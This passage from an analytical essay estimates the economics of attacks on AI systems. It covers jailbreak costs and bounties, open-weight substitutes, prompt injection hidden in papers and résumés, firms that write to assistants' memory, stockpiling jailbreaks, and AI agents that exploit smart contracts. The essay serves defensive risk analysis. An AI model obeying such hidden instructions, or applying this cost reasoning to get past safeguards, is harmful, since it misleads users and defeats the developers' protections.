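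Operations still have to be converted into dollars, and for small models the cost may be close to zero. Suppose a rented chip performs 100 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A thousand attempts with the most demanding attack would then cost about $1.40. A tenfold increase in the work factor would raise that to $14, which would not deter anyone who expected to make $100.

Cost per success, the measure that *TRACE* uses, can also mislead. Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. An attacker who picked attempts at random would therefore need almost 20 times as many for each success. But an attacker who has found a working jailbreak can reuse it. If it is universal, the cost of finding it is spread over every later use, so cost per request is the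 wrong measure.

### Bounties as prices

Developers sometimes pay outsiders to find jailbreaks before criminals do. Anthropic first tested those classifiers by challenging volunteers to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. Jikguard's *Anthropic offers $20,000 to whoever can jailbreak its new AI safety system* reports that nobody succeeded, so the $15,000 reward went unclaimed.

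At $100 an hour, the participants spent $300,000 worth of time without finding a jailbreak, but this does not show that one would have cost more than the $15,000 prize. They averaged only about 16 hours each, and many of them probably tried the same things, so their failure is much weaker evidence than 3,000 hours of failed work by one coordinated team. The people best able to break the system may not have taken part, since even a winner who had done all the work would have earned only $5 an hour. Anyone who did find a jailbreak, and knew a buyer willing to pay more than the prize, had a reason to keep quiet.

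The test conditions also affect the estimated cost. Getting answers to all ten questions is a stricter standard than FAR.AI's three quarters. The prototype also refused too many harmless questions. Refusing more questions makes a model harder to break, but few people would pay to use one that refuses nearly everything.

A public challenge in February 2025 had a different outcome. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with a demonstration version of the model. Anthropic paid $55,000 to four teams, only one of which had a fully universal jailbreak. A paid bounty shows that somebody could do the job and would accept the reward, but the search could have cost much more or less than that. A hired team would also want payment for failed attempts, which a bounty programme doesn't cover.

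A criminal might also have to offer more than the bounty, because a legal payment comes with publicity and no risk of prosecution. A finder might prefer $20,000 from the developer to a larger sum from a gang. Attackers have to outbid the developer for the same skills, so a generous bounty can raise their costs even if the safeguard stays the same.

Anthropic's maximum reward for a new universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 to $25,000 in a later invitation-only programme, according to Plushcap's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. This might mean that jailbreaks had become harder to find, or only that the company had decided to spend more. Anthropic also runs a standing programme through HackerOne for universal jailbreaks that get past its classifiers, partly to encourage reports of jailbreaks that are already public. A reward for one of those would not show what it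 cost to discover. In 2026 the company added a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.

### The cheapest adequate substitute

Each of these measures gives the cost of breaking one model, but most people who want dangerous help do not care which model provides it. FAR.AI expects an attacker whom one model refuses to try several others. The cost that matters is therefore that of the cheapest adequate substitute, meaning the least expensive way to get help that is good enough for the purpose:

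relevant cost = the lowest total, over all adequate options, of the cost to break and the cost of any extra work

According to the thrifty estimates, a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons costs $102 on Grok 4.5, $307 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,200 on the other two models. If Anthropic raised the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 to $1 million, an attacker who could use any of the four models would still pay $102. If xAI fixed Grok, the price would rise to $307. It could rise to $14,200 or more only if both xAI and Google improved their safeguards.

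Even then, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might keep the cost down. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any separate filters, and that the developer cannot fix flaws in copies it no longer controls. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of its four models, but biological help might still cost less than $14,200 if an open-weight model can provide it.

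Whether a substitute is adequate depends partly on how much work it leaves to the attacker. An attacker will pay the full cost of breaking a protected model only if nothing else can do the job for less. Suppose the protected model could do a whole job, while the best open-weight model would leave 100 hours of work at $100 an hour. The attacker would then pay up to $10,000 to break the protected model. If breaking it costs $14,200, the attacker will use the open-weight model and pay $10,000 for the remaining work. The safeguard has added $10,000 to the cost of the job, and strengthening it would add nothing more.

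That advantage is usually temporary. In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months. A strong safeguard on a leading model delays easy access to a dangerous capability until other models catch up. This delay, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer", gives defenders time to prepare.

Developers have begun to use the rule to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks first considers how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools. If it adds nothing, it gets the lowest rating, however easy it is to use. Anthropic's example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. A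 draft from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, follows the same principle. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* illustrates the principle with attacks that flood a website with traffic, which criminals can already buy as a service.

The rule can also serve a developer's interests. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that allowed searches for software flaws. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave no more help than other public models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. If true, this was a good argument that the jailbreak had not reduced attackers' costs. But if two models can each be broken for $100, both developers can truthfully make the same argument, and the cost stays at $100 until both make their models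 harder to break. The Frontier Model Forum allows for this by stressing that a score of zero does not mean a jailbreak can be ignored.

The rule applies to people who want a capability, not to those who want to affect a particular system. Someone who wants false financial news to appear in one company's chatbot gains nothing from breaking another's, so the relevant cost is that of attacking the chosen chatbot, even if every open-weight model is free to manipulate. A thief willing to target any company's AI assistant is in between, because an open-weight model can't substitute for a victim, but the thief can look for the company whose assistant is easiest to hijack.

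## Estimate what an attack is worth to someone who wants money

A thief who hijacks an AI assistant still has to turn that access into money. Herley's profit condition includes the cost of doing so and the cost of finding victims, and he argues that researchers give both far less attention than the break-in itself. The value of everything an attacker could reach is usually a large overestimate of what the attacker would gain.

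### Turning access into money

Herley's main example is the stolen bank password. A thief with one can order a transfer, but the bank will reverse most transfers once it discovers the fraud. The thief therefore needs a money mule, someone who accepts the transfer (often without knowing where it came from) and sends the money on by an irreversible method. A mule is good for one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce, so the supply of mules limits the thefts, however many passwords the thief has. This would explain reports that stolen credentials sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

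Other kinds of access were worth even less. Around 2011, criminals paid $100 to $180 for control of a thousand computers in rich countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. A buyer could use them to send spam, but a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. In another case, attackers spent several hours breaking into the journalist Mat Honan's accounts and wiping his devices. They did him a lot of harm, but Herley doubts they could have made money from their access.

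These figures are old, and new ways to collect money can change them. Herley mentions ransomware only as another possible strategy. It has since become a large criminal business, partly because victims pay in cryptocurrency, and banks can't reverse those payments.

The same gap between access and income exists for AI proxies. Suppose someone gets a chatbot to repeat false financial news. To profit, they must already hold an investment that the news would affect, enough people must believe the chatbot and trade on it, and the attacker must sell before anyone corrects the story. They must also trade through a brokerage account that identifies them. An estimate that considers only whether the chatbot repeated the news omits most of what the attacker must do to make money.

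### Finding targets worth attacking

Herley's earlier example, with one worthwhile target in 10,000 and an attacker who needs one success in 20, is easier to follow with a population of a million people, of whom 100 are worth attacking. The attacker picks targets by a visible sign, such as a job title, and half of those 100 people have it. To reach these 50 and still succeed once in 20 attempts, the attacker can afford to attack 1,000 people in total. So at most 950 of the other 999,900 people can have the sign, or about 0.1%. The sign must be roughly 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets (50%) as among everyone else (0.1%). Herley's shortcut is to divide the success rate the attacker needs by the share of targets worth attacking:

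(1 ÷ 20) ÷ (1 ÷ 10,000) = 500

If the sign were only 50 times as common, about 10,000 of the other people would have it, and the attacker would succeed about once in 200 attempts. To break even, the attack would have to cost a tenth as much.

An attacker can look for a rarer and more reliable sign, but then misses more of the people worth attacking. In an example from Herley, one target in 100,000 is worthwhile and the attacker needs one attack in ten to succeed. The selection method he considers would then reach fewer than 1% of the worthwhile targets. The attacker also needs many past victims to learn which signs work, but cannot find those victims without knowing the signs.

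Defenders can make it harder for attackers to select targets by adding decoys. Herley suggests fake online bank accounts that only waste a thief's time, and a company could similarly run AI assistants that appear to control payments but don't. Decoys are less useful against a scalable attack, whose total cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets, because the attacker can attack everybody. Herley thought few types of attack were scalable because most involve some work on each target. AI agents may now be able to do some of that work cheaply.

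### Evidence that attackers are selective

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which Herley wrote with Dinei Florêncio, starts from the observation that most Internet users appear to come to no harm each year, even though many are careless and some use their dog's name as a password. A dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but an attacker also spends time discovering all the names that open nothing. Suppose each name takes a dollar's worth of time to discover, and one in 10,000 opens an account from which the thief can take $1,000. A million names would cost $1 million and bring in $100,000. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that work on individual targets is profitable only when a few people have most of the value and the attacker can see who they are.

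Attackers are selective about methods as well as victims. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) assume that writing a new exploit is expensive but reusing an old one costs almost nothing. An attacker who wants to infect as many computers as possible should therefore keep using an old exploit until so many people have fixed the flaw that a new exploit is worth its cost. The researchers tested this on data the security company Symantec had gathered from more than a million computers by July 2013. They compared about 2.3 million pairs of successive attacks to see whether the second attack used the same flaw as the first.

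The attackers mostly used one exploit for each version of a program and preferred flaws that were easy to exploit. Even when two attacks were 1,000 days apart, they used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. The clearest exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7. Attackers exploited both, and the second exploit took almost no extra work because the code for one was essentially a rearrangement of the code for the other.

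Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that the data could also be explained by a shortage of people with the skill to write exploits, or by attackers having trouble finding suppliers. Their model accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the number of computers attacked, and does not cover attackers who pursue a few valuable targets. But if the model is broadly right, people who jailbreak AI models for profit will use published jailbreaks for as long as those work. A developer that sees only old jailbreaks therefore can't conclude that new ones would be hard to find. Jailbreaks may also resemble the Internet Explorer exception, since FAR.AI found dozens that worked on Grok 4.5 by recombining mostly public components.

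### What sellers gain from a recommendation

Neither of Herley's obstacles does much to stop a seller who wants a chatbot to recommend a product. People who ask the chatbot what to buy have identified themselves as targets, and the seller collects the money through an ordinary sale. The monthly gain is roughly

people who ask × share whose purchase changes × profit per sale

In February 2026 a BBC journalist, Thomas Germain, showed how little the manipulation can cost. Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes his account. Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, on the strength of a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. Sometimes the chatbots remarked that the page might be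 a joke. Germain added a line saying that it was not satire, and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously. (Despite Schneier's title, the speed suggests that the chatbots found the page through a web search, and not that their developers had trained them on it.)

The attack cost about $33 at $100 an hour, but it could earn Germain almost nothing, because the first term in the formula is zero if nobody asks the question. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show a flat line for searches on the topic, which made it easy to dominate.

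Suppose instead that 10,000 people a month ask chatbots for the best accounting software, that a false page changes what 1% of them buy, and that each sale brings a profit of $100. The page would earn $10,000 a month. But it would have to compete with many real reviews and with pages from rival sellers who have made the same calculation. The cost of an attack tends to rise with the gain, so we can't combine the cost of Germain's experiment with the gain from the software market. His experiment shows that some answers cost very little to manipulate, but it doesn't show the cost of manipulating an answer that is worth money.

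Penalties also affect sellers unequally. According to PPC Land (2026), Google clarified on May 15, 2026 that its spam policy covers attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search engine, but it added no new rules. Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results, Gizmodo reports. An established shop that depends on Google for customers has much more to lose than someone who can replace a banned site the next day.

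### Firms that write to an assistant's memory

Some companies try to influence every later answer an assistant gives a user. Many assistants have a memory of saved facts and preferences that carries over between conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that open the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

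Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such requests from 31 companies in emailed links. The companies were all real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products. Free software for making the buttons was already available, some of it marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

This is the best count available of commercial manipulation, but we can't use it to work out what share of companies do it, because Microsoft doesn't say how many links or companies it examined, and the count leaves out website buttons unless someone emailed the link. It also includes attempts whether or not they worked. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot.

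The companies' behaviour doesn't show that the gain is large either. If the software is free and takes an hour to install, at $100 an hour, a company needs to expect only one extra sale with a profit of more than $100 to justify the effort. A modest penalty or a small improvement in the assistants' defences might therefore stop many of these companies, but not one that stands to win a contract worth millions if an assistant recommends it.

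### Authors and job applicants

Scientific conferences and journals ask researchers to review submitted papers, and some reviewers hand the job to a chatbot. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that some authors were exploiting this by hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. It had found 17 such papers, from 14 institutions in eight countries (Crouse, 2025, *Hidden AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Papers Only Positive Comments*). The instructions were in white text or tiny type, which people overlook but a chatbot reads with the rest of the file. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 such papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication. Ten contained only an instruction to give a positive review, and three set out what the review should contain, including the trivial weaknesses to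 mention.

Lin describes his count as a lower bound. His search could find only hidden instructions that were still in the public version of a paper. Authors could have included them in the version they sent to a conference, which only reviewers and organisers would see, and removed them before posting the paper publicly.

The Decoder (2025) reports that one author, a professor at KAIST in South Korea, said one paper would be withdrawn, while Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a response to reviewers who use AI. Lin rejects this defence because catching such reviewers doesn't require asking for praise.

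The evidence that the trick works is mixed. Lin cites research in which inserted text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in his own test, hidden instructions made no difference when the user had asked the chatbot for criticism.

An acceptance helps authors' careers, so it has a monetary value even though they aren't paid for it. Suppose it is worth $10,000, and a hidden instruction raises the chance of acceptance by only two percentage points because most reviewers read the paper themselves. The expected gain is $200 for a few minutes' work, so the manipulation is financially worthwhile if there is no penalty.

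Conferences have since introduced penalties. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) bans all attempts at such manipulation in its *Peer-review Ethics*. For 2026, ICML listed it among the abuses that can lead to "cascading desk rejections", in which the organisers also reject an author's other papers without review. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) notes that another conference, ICLR, now treats hidden instructions as research misconduct. An author with four papers under review, each with a one-in-four chance of acceptance, would risk $10,000 to gain $200. The trick loses money on average if the chance of getting caught is above 2%. That chance is probably well above 2% wherever organisers check, because software can compare the text in a file with the text visible on the page, as Lin recommends.

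ICML also used the method on its reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in every paper telling any AI model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000. This exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by people who had agreed not to use AI. The organisers deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to those reviewers.

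These offences by reviewers help to estimate what an author could gain by manipulating reviews. At least 1% of reviews came from people who had promised not to use a chatbot but had apparently given one the paper and copied its answer with little change. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, although inserting a phrase is a smaller change than reversing a verdict. ICML deleted those reviews, which were also the ones an author could most easily have manipulated.

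The defence can harm honest authors. The NeurIPS conference hid similar instructions in its 2026 papers. One reviewer told The Transmitter that he had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026).

Job applicants also hide instructions in their résumés to influence screening software. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, calls the hidden instructions in papers an obvious extension of those in résumés, but neither he nor Lin estimates how many applicants do this. An applicant who gets past the software gets an interview, but may not get the job. Suppose that a hidden line raises the chance of an interview by five percentage points, that one interview in ten leads to an offer, and that the job is worth $5,000 more to the applicant than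 the next best option. The expected gain is only $25 per application, but the applicant can send the same résumé to every employer at no extra cost.

### When it pays to hold a jailbreak back

The gain from an attack can also change over time. A jailbreak is worth more on a more capable model, because the model can do more for whoever breaks it. An attacker who expects better models soon may therefore keep a jailbreak secret and use it later. But the developer may fix the flaw in the meantime, or the jailbreak may not work on the new model.

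The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* offers a simple model of this choice. Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which it has an even chance of still working. Let τ be the number of months in which AI capability doubles. The essay uses 4.3 months for τ, taken from measurements by the research group METR of how long a task AI systems can complete. It assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to the attacker's profit, so a jailbreak that earns $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Compared with using the jailbreak today, the expected value of using it after t months is

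(1 + t ÷ τ) × 2^(−t ÷ h)

The first factor is the growth in profit and the second is the chance that the jailbreak still works. The product is highest when

t = h ÷ ln 2 − τ

where ln 2 is about 0.69. If the result is negative, the attacker should not wait. With τ at 4.3 months, waiting pays only if the half-life is longer than about three months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Chance it still works | Expected value compared with immediate use |
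|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | less than a day | 99% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 5 years | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 times |

The last row uses the median time that secret software flaws stay secret, from research the essay cites, but this is a poor guide to jailbreaks. A software flaw remains until someone fixes it, while a jailbreak can also stop working when the developer replaces the model or retrains its safeguards. Other people may also find and report it, especially if the developer pays a bounty. However, some new models still fall to very common jailbreaks, according to the essay. Nobody has published a reliable half-life for jailbreaks, and the estimate depends on it more than on any other input.

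The most profitable wait also depends on how profit grows with capability. If profit doubled whenever capability did, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life of more than 4.3 months would always do better by waiting longer. If more capability added nothing to profit, the attacker would have no reason to wait.

The essay treats the jailbreak as something to use once, but an attacker who can use it repeatedly also has to choose between using it now and saving it for later. In the earlier example, each use of a $7,000 jailbreak brought in $350 and had a 5% chance of alerting the developer. Suppose the jailbreak would be worth $14,000 on the next model and has a 60% chance of surviving until then. Its expected future value is $8,400, and a 5% chance of losing that is an expected loss of $420. This exceeds the $350 profit from using it once today, so the attacker should wait. If the chance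 of survival were 40%, the expected loss would be $280, and the attacker should use it now.

The essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but it has no direct evidence. Stockpiling would make a quiet period, with no detected attacks, weaker evidence that nobody has a jailbreak. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has a working universal jailbreak. If there were an 80% chance that an owner would use it and be noticed within a year, a quiet year should lower the developer's estimate to about 17%. If most owners would wait, so that the developer would notice only 10% of them, the same quiet year should lower it only to about 47%.

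The essay suggests that we may also see few attacks because many people who could find strong jailbreaks don't try, since today's models aren't yet useful enough to them. A more capable model could lead them to try even if its safeguards were as strong as the last model's.

A developer that changes its safeguards often shortens the half-life of any jailbreak. This reduces the total a jailbreak can earn, but it also gives anyone holding one a reason to use it immediately, so the developer may see more attacks at first.

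## Recalculate when attacks are automated

Most of the estimates so far price an attacker's work at $100 an hour, roughly what a skilled person costs. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, can do some of the same work for a few dollars. The lower price raises the effort cap in proportion and changes which targets are worth attacking.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that a shortage of skilled people has protected most computer systems for more than a decade. Attackers had enough labour to study a few valuable targets, or to run crude automated attacks on everybody, but not to tailor an attack to each of thousands of victims. They add that AI agents don't need to be expert hackers to change this, because when each attempt costs little, an attacker can profit even if nearly all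 of them fail.

When failed attempts cost less, attackers can also find victims more easily. Herley's attacker, who needed one success in 20 attempts, had to find a sign 500 times as common among the worthwhile targets as among the rest. Suppose automation cuts the cost of an attempt to a hundredth. The attacker then needs only one success in 2,000, and the sign need be only five times as common among the worthwhile targets. A sign as informative as a mammogram would be more than enough. If the cost halved several more times, the attacker could stop looking for signs and attack everybody.

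### Small targets start to pay

The formula in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* subtracts the cost of finding a flaw and building the exploit from the total profit across all victims, so savings from automation matter most for software with few users. If a program has 2,000 users, each worth $5 to an attacker, an exploit would bring in $10,000. A person who needed 120 hours to build it would spend $12,000 and lose $2,000, so the attack would not be worthwhile. If an agent could do the job for $1,000, the attacker would make $9,000. The smallest program worth attacking would shrink from 2,400 users to 200. The same saving hardly affects a program with 10 million users, which was already worth attacking.

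Little-used software is also often easy to break, since few people have had a reason to attack or strengthen it. The paper therefore predicts that attackers will use language models to find thousands of simple flaws in obscure products, as well as to search for a single difficult flaw in a popular one. The model's mistakes do little to prevent this, because if 10% of attempted exploits fail when the model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the income. A small company that runs its own AI assistant has relied on the same kind of obscurity for protection, and automated attacks could remove that protection.

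Automation can also increase the profit from each victim. Criminals who break into a million computers usually do the same thing to all of them, such as locking the files and demanding a ransom, because nobody has time to read each victim's documents. The researchers tested whether a language model could do the reading, using half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords, but almost a third of its results were wrong. A language model found more than 600, with fewer than 5% wrong, but cost between $60 and $100. The researchers calculated that the extra expense would pay off if a password was worth more than 40 cents, assuming checking the results cost nothing.

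The model also found material that a search for passwords would miss, including evidence of an executive's affair. At ten seconds per email, a person would need about 1,400 hours to read the whole collection, which would cost $140,000 at $100 an hour. Using the model cost $100 in total, or about 67 cents per employee. At that price, attackers can search many people's private correspondence for blackmail material instead of only that of selected targets.

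There is less evidence on how many more attacks will follow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates that AI generally increases the number of attacks a year, as existing attackers launch more and new ones join them. It estimates a decrease only for espionage by the most capable groups. These estimates come from risk models, not counts of real attacks.

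### An automated attacker's profit and loss

The clearest accounts of what an automated attacker would spend and earn come from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain without anyone approving each payment. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in MATS and Anthropic research programmes, published a study in which AI agents searched for exploitable flaws in 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. They tested the exploits only on simulated copies of the blockchain, so nobody lost money.

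OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each contract once, at an average cost of $1.22 and $3,476 in total. It found two flaws, and its exploits took $3,694 in simulated money. In one contract, the developers had written a function to calculate a user's rewards but forgotten to make it read-only, so each use of the function gave the user extra tokens. The other contract let anyone claim trading fees if the person entitled to them had not registered an address.

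The $218 profit was a small difference between two larger numbers, so even a small change in either has a big effect on it. The table varies one factor at a time.

| Case | Cost | Income | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | $3,476 | $3,694 | $218 |
| Cost falls by half | $1,738 | $3,694 | $1,956 |
| Cost falls by half again | $869 | $3,694 | $2,825 |
| Attacker also spends 20 hours at $100 an hour | $5,476 | $3,694 | −$1,782 |
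| A rival exploits the larger flaw first | $3,476 | about $1,200 | about −$2,300 |

Halving the cost increases the profit ninefold, but halving it again adds only 44%, because the attacker cannot take more than $3,694 from these contracts. After that, a lower cost helps mainly by making smaller contracts worth scanning. At $1.22 a scan and two flaws in 2,849 contracts, a flaw has to be worth $1,738 on average to pay for the search, or $869 at half the price. The researchers excluded contracts with less than $1,000 available for trading, which removed about seven eighths of the contracts that had passed their other tests.

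The $3,476 covers only the fees for using the model, not the work of building the agent. The researchers call it a rough upper bound because a real attacker could skip contracts that look unpromising. The income is even less certain. With only two successes, the average over many such searches could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 7 flaws per search, and the attacker needs about 1.9 to break even. The experiment therefore shows that automated theft was close to profitable with 2025 models, but not that it would reliably have made money.

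But the number of tokens that Anthropic's models needed for a successful exploit fell by an average of 22% with each generation, or about every two months. If the cost of the whole search fell at that rate, it would halve in under six months. Most of the money, however, went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and that cost may not fall at the same rate.

Xiao and colleagues also report much larger sums from a test on contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. Three models produced exploits worth up to $4.6 million, with two contracts accounting for 92% of the money. The researchers say they can't calculate a profit from this test. All the contracts had a flaw, so the agents did not have to search through thousands of sound ones.

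*CyberChainBench* (2026) has the same limitation, because all 200 cases in which GPT-5.5 took a total of $57.4 million were based on known flaws. The study does show that attackers don't need to pay for the most expensive model. DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% at 37 cents a case, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at twelve times the price. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested an earlier benchmark's conclusion that finding a flaw is the main difficulty and exploiting it is comparatively easy. The best of 15 agents earned only 61.1% of the available points for exploiting flaws, and some models that were good at finding flaws were poor at exploiting them. An attacker therefore has to pay for both finding and exploiting flaws, and might use a different model for each.

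These targets are all contracts rather than AI proxies, and contracts are unusually well suited to automated attacks. Their code is often public, and an attacker can test an exploit on a private copy without alerting anyone. The same is true of an open-weight model, but jailbreaks for a closed model have to be tested on the developer's own service, where the developer can notice the attempts and close the account. The $1.22 figure is therefore a poor estimate of the cost of testing a safeguard, although small changes in cost would matter just as much for any attack that is close to breaking even.

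### When attackers and defenders run the same scan

Defenders can use the same agents to find flaws first, but someone who reports a flaw usually earns less than someone who exploits it. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, calculate how much difference this makes. They imagine one attacker and one defender who scan the same contracts at $3 a scan and have an even chance of finding each flaw first. One contract in 1,000 has a flaw. The attacker keeps its full value, while the defender gets a bounty of 10%. The attacker's average profit from a scan is

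share of contracts with a flaw × value of the flaw ÷ 2 − cost of a scan

Setting this to zero gives the value at which the attacker breaks even:

2 × $3 ÷ 0.001 = $6,000

The defender, who gets a tenth as much, needs flaws worth $60,000. The attacker can also spend the proceeds on more scans. A $100,000 flaw would pay for about 33,000 scans, while the defender's $10,000 bounty would pay for about 3,300.

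The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are rough. Gervais and Zhou describe $3 as a high estimate of the cost with their best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, but elsewhere give its average cost as $3.59, which would raise the two break-even values to $7,180 and $71,800. The formula also assumes that one side always finds the flaw. If each scan independently missed half of all flaws, each side would win the race 37.5% of the time, and the values would be $8,000 and $80,000. The tenfold gap remains in both cases because it comes entirely from the size of the bounty.

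The agent in the paper produced working exploits for 26 of 36 contracts that real attackers had robbed. *V2E* (2026) rebuilt the system from its published description and got 22, so the result appears to hold up reasonably well. The break-even values depend more on the rate of flawed contracts, put at one in 1,000, than on the agent's success rate. If only one in 10,000 had a flaw, the attacker would break even at $60,000 and the defender at $600,000.

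By the same formula, Xiao and colleagues' experiment would lose money if an attacker had an even chance of losing each race. With their costs and their rate of two flaws in 2,849 contracts, the flaws would need to be worth $3,476 on average to break even, but the two they found averaged $1,847. There was competition for both flaws. Four days after the agent found the unprotected fees, someone else discovered the flaw independently and took about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money in the other contract while the researchers were still arranging to do so.

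With ten equally good scanners, each would win a tenth of the races, and Gervais and Zhou's attacker would need flaws worth $30,000 to break even. Cheap scanning attracts competitors, who reduce what any one attacker can expect to earn. But one of the ten may still rob a flawed contract, so this competition does little to protect the contract's owner.

The tenfold gap applies to people who look for flaws in other people's contracts. An owner who scans a contract before releasing it protects its full value and doesn't have to find the flaw before someone else does. If a scan costs $3 and one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, scanning is worth paying for when the flaw could cost the owner more than $3,000, which is half the attacker's break-even value. The defender's disadvantage is therefore largest where owners don't check their own work. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, one developer never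 replied and the researchers found no way to contact the other, so neither could help.

Agents seem to be much better at repairing a flaw that somebody has already found than at finding one themselves. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 40 flaws in 25 real software systems, for which companies had paid bounties of between $10 and $30,485. The agents repaired flaws worth $69,508 in bounties but found only $9,700 worth, with each flaw counted once for every agent that repaired or found it. The best agent at repairs fixed $14,422 worth for about $21 in fees, and the best at finding flaws found $3,720 worth for about $123.

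The figures for finding and repairing flaws are not comparable, because Zhang and colleagues told the agents where the flaw was before asking them to repair it. The repair figures therefore leave out the cost of searching. The best agent at finding flaws earned about 30 times what it spent, but this does not contradict Gervais and Zhou, because every system in the test had at least one flaw and most contracts have none. That agent spent about $3 on each task and succeeded in one of eight, with an average bounty of $744, so it would have lost money if fewer than about one system in 30 had contained a flaw.

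The best agent made repairs for about 50 cents each in fees, which suggests that defenders should look for savings in the more expensive steps of finding the flaw, checking that the repair breaks nothing else and getting people to install it. Zhang and colleagues warn that their automatic tests may miss damage done by a repair.

### How attackers wear down a defence

A defence can also lose value after a developer installs it, because attackers use AI to study how it works. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models this as a contest. In his formula, the chance of a break-in is

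q₀h ÷ [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

where q₀ is the chance before either side uses AI, h is how much AI strengthens the attack, d is the defender's investment in AI, s is the quality of the information it works with, and δ is how effective that investment is. As the attacker invests more in AI, h rises and δ falls.

Suppose the chance of a break-in is 20%, and the defender's AI (with δds equal to 4) reduces it to about 5%. If the attacker then adopts AI that doubles the strength of the attack, the chance rises to about 9%. If the attacker also uses AI to find ways round the new defence, halving its effectiveness, the chance rises to about 14%. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. The discount exists only when there is a defence to get round, so a defender's investment can at first give the attacker more reason to invest.

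Whether this continues depends on how quickly the defence loses its effectiveness. If the loss is slow, even a moderate investment by the defender makes AI unprofitable for the attacker, who stops buying it. If the loss is fast, both sides keep spending heavily. At intermediate speeds, the attacker's best investment rises and then falls as the defender invests more.

Bono's main result is about sharing information between routes into a system. He compares how much one more unit of the attacker's AI raises the chance of a break-in with how much one more unit of the defender's lowers it. Suppose the ratio of the first to the second is 0.5 with only one route, which favours the defender. If the defender divides a fixed amount of attention between ten routes and learns nothing on one that helps on another, the ratio rises to 5. If whatever the defender learns on one route helps fully on all of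 them, it stays at 0.5. With half as much sharing, it is about 0.9. An AI developer might benefit from such sharing by using a jailbreak it detects in its chatbot to protect the version that other companies build into their products.

The model assumes that all routes are equally exposed and that the amount of sharing is fixed in advance and costs nothing. It measures investment in abstract units, so a developer can't use it to set a budget. Bono derives the results from assumed curves rather than records of attacks, so they show how a defence might lose its value but not how fast real defences do. Still, they are a reason to distrust old estimates of the cost to break.

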